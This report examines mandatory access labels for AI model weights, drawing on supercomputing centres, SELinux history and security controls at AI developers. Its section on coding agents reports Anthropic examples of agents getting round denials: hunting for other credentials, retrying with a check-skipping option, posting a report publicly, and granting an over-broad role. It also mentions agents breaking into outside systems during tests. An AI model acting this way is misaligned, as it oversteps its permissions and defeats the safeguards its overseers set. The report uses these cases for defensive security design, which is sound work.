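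AI developers publish little about how their research engineers work. Supercomputing centres publish more, and they run similar systems: many computers working on one job, shared storage, and a scheduler, often Slurm, that allocates computing time.

### Where false denials would come from

The MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre runs AI training alongside simulations and data analysis. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes every user there as a software developer, although software is not the main expertise of most of them. Some of the code they run is "version 0", an early prototype with bugs and no security built in. Engineers at an AI developer are usually better programmers, but they run prototypes too, and an expert's prototype can need access to a file nobody anticipated as easily as a beginner's can.

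The underlying software also changes. NIST, the US government's standards institute, says in its 2024 guide to securing these systems that users regularly modify and recompile their programs to speed them up or to keep pace with new libraries and kernels. One data-analysis package it mentions depends on 150 others. The developers of PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, publish a new build every night, which engineers install when they need an unreleased feature. A build that wrote its temporary files to a new directory could fail under SELinux for the same reason the Insights client did in 2024.

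According to NIST, machines that attach to a shared file system usually do the access checks themselves, so an attacker who can attach their own machine controls all the data. A label on model weights would therefore protect them only if every attached machine enforced the policy. Labels can also be too coarse. By default, SELinux gives every file on NFS, a common network file system, the same type, `nfs_t`, so one rule covers both weights and scratch files.

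In some places SELinux would cause no denials because it doesn't control access there. Machines in a cluster often read one another's memory directly to save time, and NIST warns that this can bypass the kernel and therefore SELinux's protection. During training, the weights are in that memory.

Containers of the kind companies use to run services, such as Docker's, are designed for users who have root, according to Prout and colleagues. The Lincoln centre forbids its users to have root, so they run a different kind and have to build their containers on their own computers, where they have administrator rights. AI developers often train on Kubernetes instead, in containers that need direct access to the processors, the fast network and the host's files. SELinux would rarely block a container running in `spc_t`, the domain Michael S. chose for his Kubernetes component, and would give it little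 protection.

An engineer with root can usually respond to a denial by running `setenforce 0`, while one without it has to wait for someone who can change the policy. Giving engineers root is riskier on a cluster than on a single server because, according to NIST, root on one compute node may amount to root on all of them. The Lincoln centre gives ordinary users no administrator rights, as US defence rules require. AI developers don't seem to have published who has root on their clusters.

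*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft that adapts general security rules to HPC systems, notes that logging out an idle user can end her interactive job and lose her place in the queue. It can also leave a job hanging, because a machine that looks idle may be waiting for another. An access denial on one machine could stall a large training run in the same way. The company pays for the reserved processors even while they sit idle, so the engineer has a strong reason to choose the quickest repair.

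All of these features make denials more frequent, harder to fix or more disruptive, except wide container privileges and direct memory access, which avoid denials by giving up protection. Nobody seems to have measured how many false denials a machine-learning engineer encounters per week under any mandatory access control policy.

### An administrator in research

In 2012, when Peltier answered the question about SELinux on the CentOS mailing list, he managed IT services for the research computing group at Simon Fraser University. He wrote that "managing SELinux in the context of research is very difficult". Yet he ran almost all his servers in enforcing mode. He could think of one exception, maybe two, which ran old code that would have taken months to figure out. He didn't turn SELinux on for desktops.

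He probably enforced SELinux where his group chose the software and left it off where researchers did, though he doesn't give that reason in his message, which is only a few lines long. Fedora made the same distinction in 2004 between system services and users' own programs. His message is one man's account of one site 14 years ago, and his servers may not have run researchers' jobs.

His two exceptions were the machines with the oldest code, which suggests that a policy can be hard to write for old programs as well as new ones. Writing a policy requires knowing what the program does, and research groups lose that knowledge when people leave. Prout and colleagues make the related point that a new class of students arrives at a university cluster every autumn.

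### What supercomputing centres do

Many researchers never decide whether to run SELinux, because the suppliers of their cluster equipment have already decided. Compute nodes on the HPE Cray EX supercomputer have it disabled by default, according to the title of Red Hat's *Why the default SELinux configuration of the HPE Cray EX Supercomputer*. Penguin Solutions' *Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux)* says that compute nodes start in permissive mode, and Microsoft's cluster service changes SELinux settings itself so that research applications will run. Warewulf, a tool for setting up cluster machines, is a partial exception. Its developers built its server with SELinux enforcing, and it can start compute nodes that use SELinux. However, they say that some high-performance libraries still require weaker security and that clusters keep most of their defences on the outside.

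Speed explains part of this. NIST writes that users may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow the system or impede research. The best measurements come from the French atomic energy agency CEA and the computer maker Atos, whose engineers tested SELinux with 15 benchmarks and applications. Wiber, Blanc and colleagues (2017), in *SELinux policy for Slurm*, report these effects:

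| Kind of work | Effect of SELinux |
|---|---|
| Pure computation, including on graphics processors | None |
| Reading and writing data in bulk | None |
| Delay in messages between machines | 3% to 4% worse on average |
| Creating files and looking up their attributes | More than 100% worse |

The last figure presumably means that these operations took more than twice as long. The slowdown matters little to a program that reads a few enormous files, which is how weights are usually stored, but it matters more to one that opens thousands of small files, as Python programs with many libraries do when they start. Training itself should be almost unaffected, so speed wouldn't be a good reason for an AI developer to leave SELinux off its training machines. The tests are from 2017, however, and newer kernels and storage may behave differently.

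The same team wrote a policy for Slurm, with separate domains for its services and for the commands that users type. The scripts that Slurm runs before and after each job were harder to confine because the privileges they need depend on the job, so the team moved them into an "open" environment outside the Slurm policy. These scripts run as root on compute nodes, so the exemption covers some of the most privileged programs on the machine.

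Under the SELinux policy that Wiber and colleagues describe, Slurm's user commands work only if they carry the right label, which stops malicious users from running altered copies. The same rule would stop a researcher from running a copy she had compiled to fix a bug. They say that using the policy needs no expertise but that developing and updating it takes "tough expertise".

Guo and colleagues accept similar exemptions in their NIST draft. Under the standard rule of "least functionality", a machine should run only the programs it needs. The draft says this can be difficult to achieve where users develop and run their own software, and recommends isolating users from one another instead. Another rule makes people log in again after a set time. The draft says centres often set that time to infinity and may add a screen lock to compensate. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the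 final version in May, with 60 rules adapted for these centres' systems.

### Rules about people instead of programs

The Lincoln centre has kept strict central rules on a system full of prototypes. Its rules mostly depend on which user makes a request, while SELinux's usually depend on which program makes it.

The Lincoln centre changed the kernel so that ordinary users can't make their files accessible to everyone, even with `chmod`. Root owns each home directory, so users can't open those up either. Users can share data only through project groups that the centre has approved, and a "data steward", usually the project's leader, decides who joins each group. Each compute node runs only one user's jobs at a time. When one program tries to connect to another over the network, a firewall checks which user is running each. It allows the connection if the same user is running both, or if the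 listening program's owner has chosen to admit a project group that includes the connecting user.

A new program needs no new rule under this system because it can do whatever its author may do, so the first version of a training script runs as easily as the finished one. Researchers notice the rules mainly when they share something. Prout and colleagues admit that some find the approved groups bureaucratic. Support staff need exceptions, so the centre wrote a tool that lets them publish datasets and AI models to everyone. The paper gives no figures for complaints, delays or requests for exceptions, so its claim that usability improved rests on the judgement of the people who built the system.

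They rejected conventional mandatory access control for this purpose. They think it has worked only in niche systems with a few well-defined projects or levels, and doesn't scale to thousands of users and project groups. They add that limited deployment has hurt the products commercially, and that one such storage appliance is no longer on sale. The argument about scale is good for a centre whose users all have different secrets, but weaker for a company that wants to protect one small category of files.

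The Lincoln rules keep users away from one another's data, but they don't stop a user, or malicious code running under her account, from misusing data that she is entitled to read, and this gap matters for weights. A label that depended on the program could in principle prevent some of this misuse. The NIST draft's preference for isolating users isn't independent support for the Lincoln approach, since Prout and Reuther worked on both documents.

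A second approach is to move sensitive work into a separate environment. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (Scheerman, Zarrabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that SURF, which provides computing to Dutch researchers, developed with Statistics Netherlands and Erasmus University Rotterdam. It uses virtual machines to create a secure environment inside the ordinary cluster. Researchers can customise this environment without SURF having to change the cluster for everyone else. The team reports low overhead. The approach suits a project that can keep its data and software inside the environment better than it suits an engineer who needs the same weights for a dozen experiments that also use outside tools.

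### What AI developers impose

The most detailed public list of restrictions on model weights comes from Anthropic, which announced stricter protections in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. System changes go through a stricter procedure. The weights stay in secure computing environments, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave them.

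The last control limits how fast data can be copied out, which makes large files such as model weights slow to steal. For example, if a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, copying them would take about 28 hours, giving the company time to notice unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic published neither figure. It called its limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until theft without detection became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already taken over much of its network.

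Such a limit applies regardless of which program sends the data, so engineers can run new code every hour without hitting it. It affects people who have a legitimate reason to move a lot of data out. Anthropic had to learn how data leaves its systems before it could set the limits, and it says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. SELinux's policy writers must also find out what legitimate programs do, but for every file and port instead of one kind of traffic.

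Approval by a second person takes more work as the number of requests grows. The work is bearable if a few people need direct access to the weights a few times a month. If every experiment that loads a model needs approval, colleagues will be approving requests all day, and on the compliance-budget view each request uses up some of their goodwill. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention how often staff request approval or how long they wait. The only effects on internal work it reports are the benefits of mapping the data flows. The longer Anthropic report behind it says the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". Researchers' own accounts of how these controls hinder their work are hard to find, and a company has little reason to advertise such problems while announcing better security.

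In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies then paused some training or testing for weeks while they tightened their controls again. Security has therefore delayed research at these companies, but the pauses don't show how much time an engineer loses to a false denial on an ordinary day, because the companies had stopped risky work altogether. The new controls were also meant mainly to limit what agents could reach, whereas the 2025 controls were meant to keep people from stealing weights.

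### Coding agents and their permission prompts

Coding agents now write and run much of the code at AI developers. Each agent uses a language model to edit files and run commands on an engineer's machine. An agent started from her terminal has her Unix permissions. Under SELinux, it would normally run in her domain too, so the same rules would apply to both, unless the policy's writers gave the agent its own domain.

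Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked its user before it ran most commands. The user's answers are the best available evidence of how developers respond to frequent security interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a fuller picture:

| What users did | Share |
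|---|---|
| Approved a request for permission | 97% |
| Approved a plan of work that the agent proposed | 61% |
| Had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with the checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Most permission requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

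The fall over a session is consistent with each interruption wearing people down. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer does. Anthropic also sells the automated check it compared them with, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures cover Claude Code users in general, not machine-learning researchers.

The quarter of sessions that start with checks off is the closest published counterpart to the share of machines with SELinux disabled. In both cases, people turned off a control to stop its interruptions. Anthropic describes the narrower alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent, as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Switching off the checks takes no maintenance. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, said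 its engineers had been pushed toward switching off the checks because they were tired of the prompts.

The rules that users wrote are also broad. Most approve everything run with an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to approving any command. Any control that identifies programs, such as a list of approved software or SELinux's domains, has the same problem, because a script that trains a model and a script that copies its weights elsewhere can both run as Python.

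In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check of agents' actions the default for its individual and team plans. A language model quickly screens an action, and if it flags the action, a slower step reviews it with more reasoning. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the quick step alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. At those rates, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions a day would have two wrongly blocked by both steps together, compared with more than 40 by the quick step alone.

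The full system made fewer false denials than the quick step but missed more. In a separate set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the quick step missed 6.6% and the full system 17%. Anthropic calls 17% a substantial improvement for people who had been running with the checks off, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. These rates don't apply directly to SELinux, because the check judges each action by what the user asked for, which a table of types can't do. But they come from AI researchers' colleagues doing real work, and there seems to be no comparable false-denial rate for SELinux in any workplace.

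Anthropic has also given examples of what agents do after a denial. One that met a login error began searching through settings files for other credentials. When a safety check stopped another from releasing software, it tried again with an option that skips the check. A third failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing records chose a role with full control of the account, an over-grant like many of the repairs in Xu and colleagues' forum cases. Anthropic picked these examples to show what its check prevents, so they don't indicate how often agents behave this way.

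Anthropic's check limits the damage from a block by giving the agent a reason for it. The agent usually finds an acceptable route, and after three blocks in a row the system hands the decision to a person. SELinux returns only "Permission denied", and the same request keeps failing until someone changes a label or the policy. To learn more, an agent must read the audit log, which normally requires root, and an agent with root can usually also run `setenforce 0`.

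## What the record predicts for mandatory labels on model weights

A company that wants mandatory labels on its model weights has to decide whether to confine everything an engineer runs or to label only the weight files and the few programs that open them. SELinux's history suggests opposite outcomes for the two designs. No AI developer seems to have published results from either, so any prediction is an analogy, and some of the analogies have better evidence than others.

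### Labels on everything an engineer runs

A policy that confines an engineer's whole environment will probably end in exemptions and overly broad permissions. The closest precedent is Fedora's strict policy of 2004, which exposed hundreds of faults and led many of Fedora's own developers to turn SELinux off. The evidence on the causes is good, because the people who ran that test recorded them and replaced the policy as a result. Nobody counted how many developers turned SELinux off or how quickly they did so. Research code should be harder to confine, since a training script changes far more often than a daemon like `ntpd`.

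The failure might not be visible. A policy team with a queue of blocked engineers can create a domain for research jobs and keep adding rules until the complaints stop. `getenforce` would then return `Enforcing` on every machine, even though the research domain could read almost every file. Google did something similar on purpose in 2013, when it made all of Android's domains unconfined and promised to tighten them later. Administrators also do it by accident. Xu and colleagues found over-grants in 38.1% of their forum cases, and in Shen's experiment, people who had only the logs made insecure fixes in 22 of 50 attempts. Neither study covered SELinux or research clusters, so they are better evidence that over-granting would happen than of how often it would.

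Temporary exemptions can last longer than planned even in a company with full authority over its staff and machines. Google's BeyondCorp project moved employees' computers off a network that could reach internal servers directly and onto one where gateways checked each user and device. Some work didn't fit the new network, so the company let those users stay on the old one temporarily. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the project's staff write that some of these exceptions "lasted much longer than initially anticipated".

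The number of exempt users at Google grew, in groups of dozens to thousands. After the first successes, management support for moving the rest waned, and Google shut down the data analysis that had shown what those users were doing. This case concerns networks instead of files, and most of Google's staff did move, but it is still good evidence that an employer's authority doesn't make exemptions temporary.

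### Labels on the weights alone

A mandatory label that covers only the weight files, and lets only a few fixed programs read them, has a much better chance of staying enforced. Fedora's targeted policy was similarly narrow, and in December 2008 most Smolt hosts whose SELinux mode was clear were in enforcing mode. Those hosts were mostly volunteers' desktops, so this is moderate evidence.

Suppose a company gives its weights a new type, `weights_t`, and writes rules that let the training, serving and backup programs read it. An engineer's shell, editor and notebook would keep all their other access, and SELinux would deny her access only if she tried to open the weights directly. But her session normally runs in an unconfined domain, so she could still open them unless the policy writers left `weights_t` out of that domain's privileges. A `neverallow` rule like Android's could then make the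 policy build fail if somebody later added it.

Keeping the programs fixed is the harder condition to meet, because a training program runs the engineer's own Python code. A label can't be used to tell whether that code is safe, so somebody has to check it before the program runs it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed published recommendation, takes this route. It describes what a company would need to resist the most capable state attackers, a level of protection that the research institute RAND named Security Level 5. The draft puts every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights inside a "Weight Enclave". Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there, and the draft bans interactive coding. Outside the enclaves, engineers can still prototype quickly, and AI models can run experiments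 that no person has fully reviewed, in confined environments with limited privileges. Sensitive operations on weights need two people's approval.

This is the same compromise as SELinux's targeted policy, with stronger isolation. Security staff from several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, contributed to the draft, which suggests that people who know the work find the division plausible. But the draft is version 0.1, and no company seems to have reported what it is like to work under it.

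The prototyping area is also inconvenient, because the draft cuts the whole network off from the outside. Data from outside must wait in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. An engineer who wants last night's PyTorch build might therefore have to wait for screening, even though no label would block her once the build was inside.

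Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour, fits this design worst. Thiergart and colleagues list it, along with training, inference and fine-tuning, as a task that needs direct access to weights. Its researchers often write a small analysis, look at the result and write another. If each version needs testing and a signature, they will be the first to ask for an exemption. A company could give them a fixed program that runs the model inside the enclave and returns only the values they request, up to a set amount of data. It could also let them develop methods on a small, unlabelled model. Neither option would suit every research question, and this group is the most likely exception to the prediction that a narrow label will stay in place.

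The label doesn't have to protect the weights by itself. The draft also requires a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, so that an attacker who defeats the other protections still can't remove the weights. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this limit may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, and they ask for creative solutions.

### Where the pressure goes when engineers can't switch enforcement off

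An engineer who can't run `setenforce 0` will probably ask for an exemption or work from an unlabeled copy of the weights.

The evidence that people will request exemptions is fairly strong. Android phone manufacturers couldn't drop enforcement, and some overused catch-all types to get their hardware working. Google's BeyondCorp team received so many requests that it judged approving each one manually to be infeasible. It let full-time employees grant themselves exceptions for a list of known problem cases, while temporary workers had to go through their managers.

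The prediction about copies is based more on how labels work than on observed cases. If a program that may read `weights_t` can also write to a shared scratch folder, files it writes there normally get the folder's type, and everyone with access to the folder can read them. An engineer might make such a copy without meaning to evade the policy, because she wants a lower-precision version for a quick test or a checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) on a faster disk.

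Copies can also leave through a route that no file label covers. *Reparo* reports that in 2023 Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data through a download link. They had attached an access token that gave full control over an internal storage account instead of access to a single dataset.

Labels can follow data into each copy, as they do in Meta's Policy Zones, which restricts users' data to approved purposes in the warehouse that feeds the company's analytics and AI training (Meta, 2025). Anything a job writes must be at least as restricted as what it read. A training job that reads labelled messaging data takes on the label, and so does the model it produces.

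The same rule applied to weights would stop the unlabelled checkpoint, but it would also label the charts, scores and sample outputs from every run. Meta calls this "label creep". If unchecked, it would extend a narrow label to the whole environment. Meta limits it through "reclassification", which removes a label from output that is no longer sensitive, under rules specific to each label. Some of those rules call for review by human experts. For weights, file size could decide many cases, since a few kilobytes of test scores can't contain a terabyte-sized model. Small files could lose the label automatically, and large ones would need a person's approval.

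### A worked example with 300 engineers

As an illustration, suppose a company has 300 research engineers, each with one machine, and each false denial wastes 40 minutes. Assume each engineer gets two false denials a week if the whole environment is labeled, and one every ten weeks if only the weights are. Assume also that each false denial has a 2% chance of leading to a lasting exemption for that machine. The chance that a machine still enforces the policy after *n* false denials is then 0.98 to the power *n*.

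| | Whole environment | Weights only |
|---|---|---|
| False denials per engineer per week | 2 | 0.1 |
| Time lost per week, all engineers | 400 hours | 20 hours |
| False denials per machine after 50 weeks | 100 | 5 |
| Machines still enforcing after 50 weeks | 13% (about 40) | 90% (about 271) |

The 400 hours are 300 × 2 × 40 minutes, the work of ten full-time engineers. They don't include the time processors sit idle while a job waits. Multiview cut diagnosis time by 62% in Shen's study, and an equally good tool would reduce the 400 hours to about 152. Labelling less would save more time than explaining denials better, though a company can do both.

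Figma, a design-software company, put a list of approved programs on all its laptops, and its experience gives a rough check on the denial rate. *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of Figma's own account, reports that the 95th percentile was three to four blocks a week once the system had settled. Two a week is plausible for a heavy user and probably too high for a typical one. Staff resolved over 90% of the blocks themselves, so 40 minutes would also be too long for most blocks. But the summary is second-hand, and a list of programs on a laptop is simpler than file rules on a cluster. Nothing published supports the 2%, which could easily be several times too high or too low.

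The formula also assumes that denials are independent and that every engineer has the same 2% chance of seeking an exemption after each one. People differ, which matters a great deal in the left-hand column. If half the engineers never seek an exemption and the other half have a 4% chance per denial, the average is still 2%, but 51% of machines would be enforcing after 100 denials instead of 13%. After five denials, the share would be 91% instead of 90%. The prediction for frequent denials therefore depends much more on this assumption than the prediction for rare ones.

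Fatigue has the opposite effect. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, so engineers may become more likely to give up with each denial. Exemptions can also spread, because an engineer who finds a way around the policy may put it in a script that her whole team uses.

Even in the better column, about 29 machines end up exempt. If exempt machines can still read the weights, an attacker needs only one. With 1,500 denials across the company in 50 weeks, the chance that no machine becomes exempt is practically zero. To have a 90% chance of no exemptions, the company would have to cut the risk that a denial leads to an exemption from 2% to about 0.007%. Helpful support cannot reduce the risk that far, so an exempt machine has to lose its access to the weights.

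Google already links restrictions to access in this way. Ladenheim and King, two of its engineers, write that employees choose a tier for each device and can have more control over it in return for less access to company data. An AI developer could likewise let an engineer have an unrestricted machine with no access to the labelled storage. The storage itself would have to refuse the connection, because the unrestricted machine would not block it.

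### How far an AI developer resembles a company with servers

Several differences favour the AI developer. It employs the people it restricts and owns their machines, so it has the authority that Ts'o said commercial software customers lacked. Its computers are also far more uniform than those of Fedora's users, whose varied environments were one of the two reasons Fedora gave up its strict policy.

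Uniformity helps less than it might seem to. Meta (2024) says that integrating Policy Zones with its own diverse systems took years, and that a complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. Authority also has to be maintained, as the waning support at Google showed.

Language models have made access policies cheaper to draft. *Reparo* used models to write policies from a project's code, comments and documentation, which took about five minutes and cost $0.55 to $1.57 per project. It then compared the policies' decisions with the expected decisions that other models generated from the same evidence.

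| Policy language | Decisions that agreed |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2% to 99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0% to 86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3% to 80.2% |

In Rego, the policy differed from the expected decision about one time in five. Some of those differences are errors in the tests, because reviewers confirmed only 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of 390 test cases. The two sets of models also worked from the same documents and could share a mistake. Human-written policies are not a high standard, since between 40.6% and 55.7% of the projects' own policies failed their language's checker. None of these languages is SELinux's, but the results suggest that a model can save the policy team typing and that someone must still review each rule.

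A policy drafted from logs can also permit access that should be blocked. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) presents LANTERN, a tool that uses a language model to turn access records into rules in plain English. Readable rules would help a reviewer, but the paper notes that the behaviour recorded in logs can differ from what the organisation intended. If engineers have been copying weights to their own folders for years, a policy drafted from the logs will permit it.

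The developer is at a disadvantage because its software changes faster than a server's and its users are more expert. Expertise can shorten a diagnosis, but it also makes workarounds easier to find. It didn't help the professionals in Schreuders and colleagues' experiment catch the Trojan horse, and Dietrich and colleagues found that experienced operators trusted their tools less.

These two disadvantages matter mainly for a broad policy that covers the engineers' own programs. A narrow policy, which labels a few very large files opened by programs that a central team maintains, avoids most of the trouble from changing software. The employer's authority and uniform machines help that team just as they would help a server administrator. The comparison with servers is stronger evidence for the narrow policy than against the broad one, because nobody has tried the broad one with modern tools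 in a company that really wanted it to work.

### What to label

AI developers should label the weights first, and perhaps nothing else for the first year. Meta recommends solving one use case end to end before generalising. Its early design for some systems was too abstract and caused significant difficulties when a large project adopted it.

Labelling the code and documents that contain a company's research ideas would be much harder than labelling its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that each person sees only what she needs. At the report's lower security levels, this mostly extends controls that companies already use. But RAND also notes that weights can sit on secured servers, while insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Labels that confined all of that would require another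 whole-environment policy. Need-to-know groups, like the Lincoln centre's approved project groups, suit insights better because access depends on the person.

The labels should be few and plain. Meta's first rules could express fine distinctions, but engineers found the blocks they caused very hard to understand and debug. Meta replaced them with flat, readable names such as `MESSAGING_DATA` and moved the difficult cases into reclassification. For weights, one type for the protected models and one for everything else may be enough to begin with. Meta kept processing separate when it couldn't track what a program did with data, and it would be reasonable to do the same with an old research tool that nobody understands.

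### Who answers a denial, and how fast

An engineer chooses whichever repair gets her working sooner. On an ordinary server, that was `setenforce 0`. When the company takes that command away, her broad alternative to a policy fix is to request an exemption, and the company controls how long that takes. If a policy fix takes an hour and works nine times in ten, while an exemption takes a working day, trying the fix first saves her time on average. If the exemption takes ten minutes and the fix takes a week, she will ask for the exemption. The policy team should therefore answer requests for fixes faster than anyone answers requests for exemptions.

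This needs a named team on duty whenever engineers work, including at night if the company runs training jobs overnight. If the narrow policy produces 30 false denials a week, as in the example, a small team could handle them personally, but it couldn't handle 600.

Much of the work can be self-service, except the part that touches weights. Figma let staff resolve blocks through its chat system. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google web page that explained why a user had been denied access and how to fix common causes. Problems with the new network made up 0.8% of the support department's issues at first and 0.3% later. This is encouraging, though the users with the most difficult work still had exemptions.

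For weights, a good denial message would name the file's label, the program that requested access, and an approved program that could do the same job. The company would have to build such messages itself. Meta has a similar debugger for its labels, Dr. Policy Zone, which uses generative AI to simplify the explanation and suggest a fix. A new rule that gives a program access to weights should still need approval from two people, since otherwise an engineer who is tired, or persuaded by a coding agent, could approve her own overly broad rule.

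### Exemptions that end

Google's staff concluded that exceptions should at least expire and require renewal, and could lapse automatically if logs show that nobody uses them. They also wanted a support team to own each exception and control who is eligible for it. Earlier in the migration, Google opened temporary access to an essential service only if the service had a concrete plan for a compliant replacement.

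Making exemptions expire would reduce the number of exempt machines more than persuasion could. If a machine has two denials a week and each has a 2% chance of leading to an exemption, it becomes exempt after 25 weeks on average. If exemptions last four weeks and the team fixes the cause in that time, the machine is exempt for four weeks out of every 29, so about 14% of machines would be exempt at any moment in the long run. If exemptions never ended, 87% would be exempt after 50 weeks. With four-week exemptions and 0.1 denials a week, the share would be about 0.8%, or two or three machines out of 300.

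Those numbers hold only if the team fixes the cause. Otherwise, the engineer is denied again when the exemption expires, and is angrier the second time. Google's staff found that waiting for teams to update their own systems didn't work. They gave each group months of notice, clear deadlines and a way to appeal to senior management, and some groups won more time on appeal. An AI developer should expect the same, and should publish internally how many exemptions exist and how old the oldest is, because management support is easier to keep when managers can see these figures.

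### A logged trial before enforcement

Google and Meta both tested new restrictions before fully enforcing them. Google first ran its new system for assigning computers to networks in an audit mode, and enabled it when the differences from the old assignments were "sufficiently few". It also put a simulator on employees' computers that logged the traffic the new network would block. Users could also have it block that traffic to test enforcement, then switch the blocking off again. Meta's tools simulate a new label's effects, suspend enforcement for the flows it would break, and list those flows for engineers to clear one by one.

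An AI developer could do the same with permissive mode while its existing permissions and network limits continue to protect the weights. It should state the threshold for enforcing in advance, because a team that decides afterwards what counts as few can talk itself into enforcing too early or never enforcing.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 false denials per engineer per week. At that rate, a pilot with 30 engineers over four weeks would produce 12 false denials on average. If denials arrive independently, it would produce six or fewer less than 5% of the time, so six is a reasonable pass mark. Denials tend to come in bursts when software changes, so the pilot should include at least one major update of the training software.

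Counting interruptions from SELinux's permissive log needs care, because the log misses some denials and includes others that enforcement wouldn't produce. The team should rebuild the policy without its `dontaudit` rules for part of the trial. It also has to ask engineers which logged accesses they needed, since reading weights directly from a notebook may be legitimate work or a habit the label is meant to end. Enforcing the policy on volunteers for the final two weeks would catch what the log missed.

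A pilot could track these measures, with thresholds that are matters of judgement:

| Measure | Suggested threshold before wider enforcement |
|---|---|
| False denials per engineer per week | Below 0.1 |
| Median time to a working narrow repair | Under an hour, and shorter than the wait for an exemption |
| Exemptions past their end date | None |
| Exempt machines that can still read weights | None |
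| Repairs that an independent reviewer judges too broad | Fewer than one in 20 |
| Weight-sized files outside labelled storage | None without an explanation |

A low denial count alone doesn't show that a policy works, since a policy that permits everything would produce no denials. The pilot should include a scoring program like the one in Schreuders and colleagues' experiment. Running from an ordinary engineer's account, the program would try to read the weights, copy them to scratch storage and send them out. If any of those attempts succeeds, the policy isn't ready, even if it has caused few complaints.
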